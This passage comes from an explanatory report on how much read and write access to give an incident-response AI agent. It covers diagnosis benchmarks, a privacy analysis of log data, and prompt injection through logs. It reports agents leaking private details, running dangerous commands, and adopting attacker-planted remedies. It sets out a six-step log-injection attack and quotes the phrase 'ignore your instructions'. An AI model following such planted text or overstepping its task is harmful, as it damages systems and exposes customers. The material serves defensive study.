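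Some agents did harm, which is more worrying for anyone granting write access. With Kimi K2.5, four of the methods left 24% to 50% more traffic with errors or long delays than when nobody intervened. The same four methods improved matters with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure comes from only three runs, so some of the difference could be chance. Still, an organisation can't assume that an agent's failed repair will leave the system no worse.

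### Whether more context improves a diagnosis

Few experiments keep the incident the same and change what the agent can read. Those that do suggest that the kind of information matters more than the amount.

Background knowledge had the largest measured effect. In *TraceBench* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used simulated measurements to look for the causes of faults. Their accuracy fell by 20 to 32 percentage points without a description of the system that produced the data. In three of four cases they also used more tokens (units of text), perhaps because they had to infer the missing information from the numbers. Solved examples helped little when agents already had the description.

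How much telemetry helps depends on its type. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models, withholding logs, metrics or traces in turn. Without metrics, the models were typically 7 to 15 points worse at locating the fault. Without logs, they were up to 13 points worse at naming its type. But they often did better without traces, which produced too many alerts and led the models to follow calls between services while overlooking other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) likewise got its best results from logs and metrics together.

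These were mostly small or older models, and the best of them identified both the location and the type of the fault in only 36% of cases on the easier of two systems. A stronger model might make good use of traces. Riddell and colleagues also gave every agent a map of the system's components, so their experiment doesn't show how much knowing the topology helps.

More telemetry stops helping once an agent can make the diagnosis without it. Qi and colleagues gave each method logs alone, then added Kubernetes events, then metrics and system state. With all the data, a simple statistical classifier's share of valid repairs rose from 6.6% to 46.0%, and Qwen's rose from 32.1% to 48.0%. GLM's stayed at 61.9%. It had identified almost every faulty service from the logs, and the extra data didn't help it choose a better repair.

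Retrieval, where software looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt, did help the models choose an action. Among correctly diagnosed incidents, GLM chose a valid action 32% of the time without retrieval and 61% with it, and the other four models improved too. Qi and colleagues describe the models with retrieval as "constrained", so part of the gain may come from narrowing the possible answers. The gain is still a hint that an agent allowed to make repairs benefits more from runbooks than from another stream of measurements.

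Access to past incidents might help agents in the same way, but the evidence comes mostly from studies of people. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites studies in which engineers needed less effort to deal with an incident once they had linked it to earlier ones. Current agents usually discard what they learned when an incident ends. Giving them an organization's old tickets seems a sensible experiment, though the tickets may contain customers' details.

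Every agent diagnosed fewer problems when Clark and colleagues added irrelevant signals through brief, harmless disturbances, such as restarts of unrelated programs. The diagnosis rate of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents tended to blame the first plausible anomaly they found, and several dismissed evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit that explanation.

This suggests filtering the data before the agent reads it, but the results are mixed. *TeleGen* (2026) tested an agent that repairs newly generated web applications, which is a different job from running a live service. Raw telemetry raised its success rate from 67.7% to 74.8%, and a condensed version raised it to 76.2%. In SREGym, Stratus, which filters telemetry before the model sees it, diagnosed fewer faults than Claude Code with the same model (61.5% against 72.6%, without the added disturbances)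 but used about half as many tokens. The two agents differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that filtering caused the difference in diagnosis.

Access also helps only if the agent uses it. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could both query metrics and traces in SREGym, but these queries made up only 2% to 3% of their tool calls. In one problem where the disk was returning errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never suggested checking the disk. Longer investigations don't reliably solve this. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested frontier models on diagnosis with IBM's ITBench-AA. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 47%, and GPT-5.5 scored 46%. The number of steps per task varied almost threefold between models, but the models that took more steps weren't more accurate.

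### Whether reading or writing is worth more

On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from letting the agent read. A diagnosis is useful even if the agent can't act on it. In SREGym, the agents using Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took two to five minutes on average to submit a diagnosis. An engineer at the shop who gets a correct diagnosis that quickly can roll back the checkout configuration in another minute. If the diagnosis is wrong, the engineer loses some time, but the agent hasn't changed anything.

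Write access also saves the time spent waiting for the engineer if the agent's repair is right. At three in the morning, that could prevent half an hour of lost orders. But agents are least reliable at repair, especially when a test also counts side effects. The evidence for letting the shop's agent make changes is strongest for restarting a service and running more copies of it, where Qi and colleagues' models rarely chose wrongly.

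This ranking is an inference from separate tests. None of these studies compares an agent that can repair a system with the same agent advising an engineer on the same incidents. The most useful measure for that comparison would be total downtime. The ranking may also somewhat undervalue write access, because attempting a repair can test the diagnosis. Some agents in SREGym discovered that their diagnosis was wrong only when their fix failed. A read-only agent can't learn this way unless an engineer tries the fix and reports back.

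## Deciding what the agent may read

An agent with only read access can't delete a database, but it can still do harm by passing on what it reads. If its model runs on an outside provider's machines, every log line the agent opens is sent there, and some of it may also appear in the agent's report. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent should see only what the task needs. This principle is much less useful for deciding who may receive the material afterwards, which is the problem contextual integrity addresses.

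### The five parts of a flow

Nissenbaum developed the theory in 2004 to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which the leading theories of privacy had not explained satisfactorily. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres with their own rules. Her 2010 book calls these spheres contexts. Each context, such as medicine, education or voting, has its own roles, activities, norms and purposes.

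Some of a context's norms govern information about people. Nissenbaum describes these norms by five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, the person it is about
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a salary or an email address
- the transmission principle, the condition under which it may pass, such as confidentiality, consent, legal compulsion or need

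Whether information may properly be shared depends on the roles of its sender, recipient and subject. For example, a woman may properly see a patient's blood test as his doctor but not as his neighbour.

Judging a flow requires a value for all five parameters. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) cites surveys in which people interpreted a practice differently when its description left out a parameter. So nobody can answer "May the agent read email addresses?" until someone specifies whose addresses they are, where they come from, who ends up with them and on what terms.

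The same article distinguishes privacy from secrecy. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income loses no privacy, because both expect the landlord to ask for it. Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that privacy means collecting as little as possible.

The evaluator assesses a new practice in two stages, first comparing its information flows with the existing ones. If the people involved, the type of information or the transmission principle has changed, the practice is a prima facie violation, which means it is presumed wrong unless further argument justifies it. Nissenbaum admits that a theory which stopped there would condemn nearly everything new. The evaluator therefore considers the interests of those affected, then wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context itself. For example, doctors depart from strict confidentiality when they report certain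 diseases to public health officials. Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the aims of medicine, and not simply because other people's interests outweigh the patient's.

She gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because she thinks they usually represent a settled compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive, since some practices survive only because they suit the powerful. So a company assessing itself can't justify a flow of customer data just by pointing out that its staff have always done it.

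### One log line on its way to a ticket

Suppose one line in the checkout log records that a customer's payment timed out after nine seconds, and includes the email address the customer gave the shop to get a receipt. Before the shop had an agent, the engineer on call could open the log during a fault and had to keep its contents within the team. Few customers would be surprised that staff look at failed orders to fix them, though they may never have heard of logs. We can take this arrangement as the existing norm.

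The line now passes from the log to the agent. The sender, subject and type of information stay the same, but the recipient changes from an engineer to a piece of software. An agent reads far more lines than an engineer does and can join them together, even if one sees it as the engineer's tool, much like a search program. Nissenbaum's 2019 article is largely about how the norms that suit separate pieces of data may not suit what someone can infer by combining them. Together with the delivery and support logs, a payment timeout becomes part of a record of what one person bought, when, and what they complained about. If the agent reads the line only to find the fault, though, the purpose is the same as the engineer's. The presumption against the new recipient is then easy to overcome, and passing the line to the agent breaks no norm.

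The agent next sends the line to the company that runs the model. This recipient is an outside firm, and the transmission principle depends on the contract. If the provider may use the line only to compute a reply and must then delete it, the arrangement is close to the one the shop already has with the cloud company that stores its logs. If the provider may keep the line and train models on it, the customer's address serves a purpose unrelated to the order, and the transfer probably breaks a norm. The five parameters don't separate these two cases very cleanly. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 she was increasingly inclined to agree.

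Finally, the agent opens a ticket about the fault and quotes the line as evidence. Contractors who maintain the shop's web pages can read the tickets. The recipient changes again, and so does the transmission principle, because access during a fault has become standing access for anyone with a ticket account. The contractors may need to know that payments are timing out, but the address doesn't help them fix anything. Including it serves neither the customer's interests nor the purposes of running a shop. This hop clearly breaks a norm, however good the contract with the model's provider is.

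This can happen without any access control failing. The agent is allowed to read the log and write the ticket, and the contractors are allowed to read tickets. As Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, fixed rules can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination but not from oversharing with an approved one. The shop therefore has to consider the ticket when it decides whether the agent may read the log line. It could strip the address from the ticket, but masking it before the agent reads the log is safer because that also keeps the address from the provider and from anywhere else the agent might later write.

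### Comparing need with appropriateness

Need is only one of Nissenbaum's transmission principles. Least privilege looks a lot like contextual integrity with that principle alone applied everywhere, although it also covers things that have nothing to do with people. Least privilege also withholds everything the agent's task doesn't require, while contextual integrity gives a reason to withhold something only when a norm forbids the flow. Each standard can therefore allow access that the other rules out, as these examples from the shop show.

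| | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the diagnosis | Checkout's response times and the list of recent deployments | Customers' real addresses, when checkout fails only for addresses in an unusual format and the model's provider may keep what it receives |
| Not needed for the diagnosis | The runbook for the warehouse's label printer | Customers' addresses in an ordinary slowdown, copied into a ticket that contractors read |

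The decision is easy in the two cells where the standards agree, but hard when the agent needs information it shouldn't have. Redaction is the usual remedy, and it works better if the software replaces each address with a code that stays the same for each customer, so the agent can still see that one customer tried to pay six times. In the table's example, though, redaction would remove the evidence, because the fault is in the addresses' format.

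A small program inside the shop could preserve it by sorting the failed orders by address format and giving the agent a summary, such as that every failed address contains an apostrophe. The shop could also give the agent made-up addresses in the same format and let it reproduce the fault on a test copy of checkout. If neither is possible, an engineer can look at the real records and report the findings, or whoever is responsible for customer data can approve an exception. Leaving the engineer until last makes sense because the other remedies can work while everyone is asleep.

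Information that is appropriate but unnecessary, like the runbook for the label printer, is a milder problem because customers have no complaint if the agent reads it. The shop still has practical reasons to leave it out, since irrelevant signals made agents worse at diagnosis in SREGym and any extra document might contain instructions planted by an outsider. But nobody can be sure in advance that the runbook is irrelevant. Checkout may turn out to be slow because it waits for the printer's queue. The shop can leave such material out by default and make it very easy to request, perhaps with automatic approval, since it is harmless.

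This difference in timing seems to be the most useful result of the comparison. The shop can decide what is appropriate for the agent to read before any fault occurs, because the reasons for keeping customers' addresses from contractors don't change from day to day. It often can't tell what the agent needs to read until the diagnosis is well under way. So the shop should set the outer limit in advance, based on what is appropriate, and within that limit give the agent only what it needs at any moment.

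### Whether the agent can do the sorting

The shop could skip all this work if it could let the agent read everything and trust it to pass on only what the recipient should see. Two benchmarks have measured how well agents do this, though with office and personal messages rather than server logs.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated company. In each of 125 cases, a user asks the agent to find material in emails, chats and documents and send someone a message based on it. The researchers wrote 25 of the cases by hand, and Gemini 3 Pro generated the other 100, with people filtering its output. The messages are split equally between those sent to superiors, to subordinates, to peers, across organisational lines and to outsiders. The agent normally finds four items that the message must include and four on the same subject that the recipient shouldn't see. GPT-5.2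 simulates the office software and judges which items ended up in the message.

The nine models tested included at least one unsuitable item in the message in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also left out almost half of the necessary items. GPT-5 included 93% of the necessary items and leaked at least one unsuitable item in 28% of cases. The real rates are probably a little higher, because the judge missed leaks more often than it reported false ones.

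Agents that shared more of the information they should also tended to share more of what they shouldn't, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4 across models and kinds of recipient. Models leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues. The lower leakage to outsiders is somewhat reassuring for a message to a contractor, but less so for a ticket, because a ticket looks internal and an agent may not know that outsiders can read it.

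The finding most relevant to reading scope is the effect of the amount of material. Fu, Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with between one and twelve items of each kind. As the number of items rose, the proportion of cases with a leak rose steadily, and the agent conveyed much less of what was necessary. But the share of unsuitable items that leaked fell. Both can happen because more items create more chances for a leak. If each of four unsuitable items independently has a 10% chance of leaking, there is a 34% chance that at least one leaks. With twelve items at 5% each, that chance is 46%. For a shop that has obligations to every customer, the chance that someone's details get out matters more than the share of items leaked, and it grows with the amount the agent reads. Longer items helped the agent convey what was necessary, but also made it leak more.

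A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Of three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more but also leaked more. The researchers suggest that small models can't repeat sensitive details they overlook in long documents, and that larger models defer more to the user. Both explanations are plausible, but the size comparison isn't enough to distinguish them, and it covers only one older model family. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason reduced leaks only slightly.

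Pressure from the user had a larger effect. When the user asked GPT-5 to be thorough and include all relevant context, it leaked noticeably more. An engineer who tells an agent to write a complete ticket is making much the same request. A stronger version, in which the user also pointed the agent to particular sources, nearly doubled the proportion of cases with a leak. That result is harder to interpret because, in the example the researchers print, the user explicitly tells the agent to mention a colleague's delayed promotion and a personnel case. The test therefore partly measures whether the agent will refuse a direct order.

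*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested fifteen newer agents on a benchmark called AgentCIBench. Its 117 scenarios take place in a personal workspace with six applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. In one, a colleague called Nora wants a status update, and the user asks the agent to send her what remains on the to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent her all twelve items, including a visit to the vet and the name of an outside business contact.

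Twelve of the fifteen agents leaked something in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated search had selected scenarios in which other agents completed the task and leaked. Goel and Gurevych therefore advise reading the results as a ranking.

The models' ranking complicates the finding about larger models. Among agents that completed more than three quarters of the tasks, the leak rate in the scenarios they attempted ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A very capable model can have a low leak rate, but an organisation can't infer this from capability and has to test for it. It also has to count refusals, because they can make a model's leak rate look lower. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19% of scenarios, partly because it declined to act in 42% of them. When it did act, it leaked in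 32%. A low leak rate in one setting also may not carry over to another. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to operate the applications itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message.

The two benchmarks differ on how much instructions help. In AgentCIBench, Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that recipient, before writing. Leaks in attempted scenarios fell from 52% to 16%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63% to 86%. In *CI-Work*, similar instructions reduced GPT-5's rate of cases with a leak only from 28% to 22%, and the share of necessary content it conveyed fell from 93% to 85%. One likely reason is that GPT-5 was already conveying nearly all the necessary content, so that share had more room to fall than to rise. The instruction is easy to add, and the shop may as well use it for tickets, but it shouldn't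 count on as large an effect as in AgentCIBench.

Goel and Gurevych also tried using a separate model as a filter, which removed private material from each finished message without knowing the task. Leaks fell from 38% to 10% of scenarios, but task completion fell from 63% to 23% because the filter also removed necessary items.

Tran and colleagues propose a better-informed check, in which a separate program would run alongside each agent and intercept everything the agent sends. The program would compare the sender, recipient, task and data labels with the organisation's norms, then allow the message, redact it, block it or ask the user. This is a reference design, and the organisation would have a lot of work to do in labelling the data and writing down the norms. Cases that require interpretation would go to another model, so some of the uncertainty would return.

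Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which led the Incident-Arena repair test, are in neither benchmark and may well be more careful. Still, the shop has little reason to rely on any model's discretion to protect the email address in its checkout log, because the address is in a known field and a simple program can mask it every time. A model's judgement is more useful for free text, such as a support chat in which a customer explains both the fault and why the order is urgent, because a fixed rule can't identify which of those sentences is private.

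### Network maps, passwords and unsettled norms

Much of what an operations agent reads, such as network maps, firewall rules and database passwords, isn't about any person. Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and one of her five parameters is the person the information concerns. Someone could fairly object that her theory doesn't apply to most of the agent's operational context.

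The objection is right about only part of the material. A deployment record names the engineer who made the change, and a trace may contain the network address of a customer's device. Nissenbaum herself points out that the norms don't apply to raw signals such as mouse clicks or bare coordinates, because these appear to have no meaning, even though someone may later infer a great deal about a person from them. Logs are full of such signals, so the practical answer is to judge telemetry by what the agent could work out from all of it together.

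For information that isn't about anyone, the shop can leave out the subject and keep the other four parameters. *CI-Work* does this in effect, since its unsuitable items include source code, system settings and security reports. This works reasonably well for a network map, which may go to the engineer on call, and to a security auditor under a promise of confidentiality, but not into a ticket that contractors can read. Because these norms come from contracts and security policy rather than from what customers expect, the theory is still a good checklist but no longer explains why anyone would be wronged.

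Least privilege is a better rule for passwords and other secrets. An agent that restarts checkout through a tool doesn't need to see the tool's password, so you can withhold it without looking up a norm or weighing anything. Unlike an address, a password can also widen the agent's authority once the agent reads it, as the token did at PocketOS.

A more troubling objection is that agents don't yet operate in a setting with well-defined norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the 30 experts at a workshop in Valencia in March 2026 wanted to discard contextual integrity altogether for this reason. Others thought its central intuition was sound and only its application had to change. Participants also pointed out that one instruction can lead an agent through several contexts at once, and that agents help to shape the norms people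 would judge them by.

The second group seems to have the better case about the customer's address, because the relationship between a shop and its customers is older than operations agents, and people already had expectations about receipts and contractors. The objection is stronger for information about staff. Suppose engineers write frank notes after each incident, including who was tired and who typed the wrong command, so that colleagues can learn from them. An agent that reads all the notes could tell a manager which engineer makes the most mistakes. No settled norm covers that, because until now compiling such a list was too tedious for anyone to do.

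According to Nissenbaum's 2019 article, an evaluator facing a case without a precedent can skip the comparison with earlier practice, map the five parameters, and go straight to interests, values and purposes. For the notes, this gives a fairly clear result, because engineers who fear such a list will stop writing honestly, which defeats the purpose of the notes. But the method doesn't rank these considerations, so careful evaluators may reach different conclusions. When three office workers judged whether sharing was appropriate in 200 items from *CI-Work*, pairs of them agreed on 81% to 89% of the items, and those were invented cases in familiar office settings. The shop should expect some disagreement and needs someone with the authority to make the decision and write it down.

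### Setting the reading scope

An administrator decides what AWS's agent may read by choosing what to include in an Agent Space. The shop could create one space for checkout alone, one for all 30 services, or something in between.

AWS warns that too narrow a space can hide causes outside it, and the slow shared cache would be one. The agent may not report that it has reached the limit of what it can read. It could well blame the first plausible anomaly inside the space, as agents often did in SREGym, and give a confident wrong answer that the engineer then loses time checking.

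A space that is too wide exposes more customer data and gives the agent more to be distracted by. It also lets people learn about records they couldn't open themselves, because anyone who may use the space can ask the agent about anything it can read. Jenkins and colleagues describe this as a new form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. For example, a junior developer with no access to the payment logs could ask the agent why a particular customer's card failed.

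That suggests asking whether the shop would let every person in the space read everything in it directly. If not, it should remove some people, remove some data or split the space. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar split for personal assistants, with separate credentials for work and private life, so that services can reject actions that cross from one to the other. The shop could separate support chats from telemetry in the same way.

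The boundary can differ by type of data. Riddell and colleagues found that metrics such as response times help agents locate faults. Metrics also rarely identify anyone, whereas logs often do, so the shop can give the agent broad access to metrics and narrow access to logs. It can do this within a single role by naming the permitted operations one by one, as AWS advises. With the shared cache, the agent would see from the metrics that the cache is slow and could then ask for its logs.

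The shop could set the scope in this order:

1. List everything checkout depends on, including the services it calls and any machine, cache or database it shares with others. Give the agent metrics and configuration for all of these, and logs only for checkout and the services it calls directly.
2. Search that material for passwords, tokens and keys, and remove them before considering anything else. Configuration files and old tickets are likely places to find them.
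3. For each remaining type of information about people, write down the five parameters at every hop, as far as the last person who could read it. Judge the flow by its least suitable recipient, which for the log line was the contractor and not the agent.
4. Mask, summarise or replace whatever fails that test before it reaches the agent. Where the remedy would destroy the evidence, name the person who will look at the original.
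5. Take the last twenty or so faults and check whether the information that revealed each cause falls inside the boundary. If several causes lie outside, the boundary is too narrow. A source that helped with none of them is a candidate for removal, though twenty faults are too few to rule out a rare one.
6. Decide who answers the agent's requests for more, especially at night, and keep a record of them. A source that the agent requests every week, and that people always approve, probably belongs inside.
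7. Go back to the third step whenever a recipient or a condition changes. A new model provider counts, and so does a change in the provider's terms, a new group of contractors with ticket accounts, or a connection between the agent and the company's chat. The agent's own permissions may stay exactly the same in all of these cases, so a review that looks only at permissions would miss them.

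## Protecting the agent from hostile text in logs and tickets

The checkout log records whatever outsiders send to the shop. If a stranger types a paragraph into the username field and the login fails, the error message usually repeats the paragraph so that an engineer can see what went wrong. The engineer can tell from its position that a stranger wrote it, but an agent receives it as plain text among thousands of lines of evidence and may mistake it for part of the diagnosis. Anyone who can trigger an error can therefore send text to the agent without a password or permission, so letting an agent read the log is risky even if it never passes on a customer's details.

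*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends treating cloud logs as partly written by attackers. The cloud provider fills in some fields, but the client supplies others, such as file names, request parameters and the string that identifies the browser. More accurate logging doesn't help, because an accurate log copies the client's text exactly. Support tickets are even harder to protect because an outsider may write the whole text.

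### From a failed request to a command

An attack on the shop's agent could take these steps:

1. An outsider sends requests that are bound to fail, for example for a product that doesn't exist, and puts a message in a field the shop is likely to log. The message gives a false explanation of the failures and a remedy that would help the attacker.
2. The shop's software writes the errors to its log, along with the message.
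3. The failures set off an alert, or the outsider waits for some other fault, and the agent starts to investigate.
4. The agent fetches recent errors, which puts the message into the model's prompt beside genuine records.
5. The agent adopts the false explanation as its diagnosis and the remedy as its plan.
6. If the agent has a tool that can run the command, it runs it. Otherwise it recommends the remedy to the engineer on call.

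*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models run a command planted in this way. Shah placed 32 attack texts and 10 harmless ones in real AWS resources, including application logs, error reports and software build output. Eight models investigated these resources with tools that appeared to run any command, but the test software only intercepted and recorded what they tried. One set of instructions told the model that it could investigate and fix problems. Another added that it should report its findings and carry out no fixes. Each model saw each text five times under each set of instructions, so it faced 160 attack trials under each.

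| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
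| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

With one added instruction, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials, which is a large effect for so little effort. Llama still ran it in 30% of trials, however, so the instruction isn't a substitute for taking the tools away. Shah counted the commands that models ran, not the remedies they recommended, so the zeros in the last column don't mean that the models' reports were sound.

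These rates are probably higher than they would be in a real deployment, because Shah's agents could try any command. Shah also wrote the attack texts by hand and identified dangerous commands by pattern matching, which will have misclassified some commands.

### Why noticing an attack isn't enough

The most effective attack texts looked like ordinary operations material. GPT-4o did not run the planted command in any of five trials of one crude attack, but ran it in all five when the text cited an invented procedure number. Devstral's stated reason for running a planted command was that the logs documented the resolution.

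Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities, because both Claude models detected most attacks but still ran dangerous commands. The totals alone don't prove this, because each model's detection rate and rate of running dangerous commands add up to less than 100%, so every dangerous command could have come from a trial in which the model detected nothing. A trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence. Gemini identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address to which it would have sent data. But it still accepted the planted text's account of what was wrong and ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

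A model can also refuse the planted command and then choose a dangerous one of its own, because the fault still seems to need fixing. All of Sonnet's dangerous commands arose this way. Shah attributes them to the influence of the planted text, which seems likely, since Sonnet ran none in 50 trials with harmless logs. The explanation is weaker for Opus 4.6, which ran dangerous commands in 18% of its trials with harmless logs, slightly more often than with hostile ones. Llama ran them in 44% of its trials with harmless logs, so it would be a risky choice for this job even without an attack.

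Separate filters did worse than the models. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attack texts, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one. AWS's filter doesn't inspect what tools return, so it never examined the logs. The other three filters detected the same texts when the surrounding log format was absent. Shah suggests that timestamps, service names and error traces lead a classifier trained on cruder attacks to treat a planted command as normal operational content.

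### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5. When the model acted as a browser agent, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A review of a later system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model), *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, finds that resistance to planted text has improved again.

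Progress has been uneven. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for putting this under a reassuring headline. Mythos 5 also scored 2.6% on the Gray Swan test, better than Opus 4.8. The two results are compatible if they come from different tests.

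Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how much the setting matters. VentureBeat reports Anthropic figures showing that all 200 attacks on it in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had still succeeded by then. In LogJack, the same model ran the planted command in 8.8% of trials. So a score of zero for browsing is encouraging, but the shop would need to test the model on its own logs.

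The number of attempts matters because an outsider can send failing requests with almost no effort. Still, repetition helps attackers less than it would if each attempt were independent. In that case, attacks on Opus 4.6 would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts. The model evidently resisted some attacks however often they were repeated.

### A plausible explanation as the weapon

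*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes an automated attack that uses failed requests to lead an agent to a harmful remedy. The attack tool starts with no inside knowledge. It explores an application's public pages, then sends malformed requests that carry the planted text and cause enough errors to set off an alert. The researchers tested it on a demonstration social network, hotel booking site and online shop, using two agent designs, each running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

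The attacker wanted the agent to install software from a hostile source, return a service to a version with a known security flaw, or weaken a security setting. Across 180 trials, the agent chose the attacker's remedy about 90% of the time. The attack succeeded in 92% of trials on the online shop, even though only 5.5% of requests to the shop left planted text in its telemetry. It worked least often on the hotel site (82%), where planted text could enter only through web addresses, which garbled it.

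Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injection texts of the "ignore your instructions" type, and all of them failed. The agent identified the telemetry as malicious in more than half of those trials. The successful texts instead offered an easy solution to the task the agent already had, so they contained little that a model trained to refuse conflicting instructions would refuse. Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the successful texts, even though both examined every line separately, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15%.

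Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o, and current models may well be much harder to fool. Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the harmful remedy, even without carrying it out. The more lasting finding is that agents often supported the remedy with accurate details the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer who receives such a recommendation sees a well-researched diagnosis, with no sign that its central claim came from a stranger. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on an engineer approving changes before they are made.

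### Removing outsiders' text from the logs

The same researchers built AIOpsShield, a defence that replaces text that may have come from users, without trying to recognise attacks. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a marker word through every application input it can find, then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. A language model writes a template for each kind of entry that contains the marker, showing where it appears. From then on, software replaces any text in those positions with a neutral name, such as "User#12", before the agent sees the entry. The same value always gets the same name.

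With the defence in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. The researchers also tested an agent with and without the defence on 12 ordinary fault tasks, three times each. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it. This is only partly reassuring, because the agent never solved five of the tasks either way, so only seven could have revealed a loss in performance. The tasks also involved faults that customers' text could not have caused, such as a wrong port number. If customers' text did cause a fault, the neutral names would hide the cause, just as redaction would.

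The shop would treat customers' email addresses in nearly the same way to protect privacy, and one program could do both jobs. Each job needs its own list of fields, though. A browser's identification string belongs on the hostile-text list because an outsider can write a paragraph in it, even though it reveals little about anyone. The name of the engineer who deployed checkout belongs only on the privacy list, since it is personal but no outsider chooses it.

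The defence has gaps that the test couldn't show. Pasquini and colleagues reran their original attacks without adapting them to the defence. They also acknowledge that the setup may miss a place where hostile text can enter, that the templates may not match every input, and that some log entries have no regular structure to match. Support tickets have very little such structure, and replacing everything the customer wrote would leave nothing to read. Hostile text can also arrive by routes that a log filter doesn't cover. Shah mentions a case in which an attacker planted a prompt in the Amazon Q Developer extension for a code editor, telling the assistant to delete storage and shut down machines.

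When the agent does need the customer's words, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends limiting their length, marking where they begin and end, and telling the model that they are data. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested similar marks and warnings on GPT-4o mini, which had to assess logs of attempted break-ins while an attacker tried to make it overlook them. The marks and warnings reduced the attacker's average success rate, across several tasks and kinds of attack, from 26.6% to 17.3%. Scrubbing suspicious phrases as well reduced it to 13.2%. Using the marks and restricting the model's answers to prepared forms, without scrubbing, reduced it to 11.8%. GPT-4o mini is an older, small model, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that most of the risk remained after the hostile text was marked.

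### The Rule of Two

Filters and masks reduce the chance that hostile text will influence the agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assumes that some of it will get through and limits what a hijacked agent could then do. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes input that may be untrustworthy
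- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

A session here means a stretch of work with one context window, the text the model can see at one time. The rule works because a serious attack requires the attacker to get text to the agent, reach something valuable through it, and then alter that or send it out. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does.

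An incident responder appears to need all three, because it reads logs that customers help to write, has access to the shop's live systems and customer data, and is supposed to repair things. The rule is stricter for this agent than it first appears, since any agent that can change a live system already has access to a sensitive one. A single session on the live shop may therefore read what outsiders write or make changes, but not both. The agent may combine the two only in a test environment.

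Meta's example of an agent that changes production systems is a coding agent that reads only material from approved authors. Applying that restriction to the incident responder would remove the logs, which Riddell and colleagues found useful for naming the type of fault. The shop could use sanitised logs as a compromise, but this leaves out the tickets and depends on the templates being complete.

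The rule covers only prompt injection. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so it would not have prevented the accidental deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

### A reading agent and an acting agent

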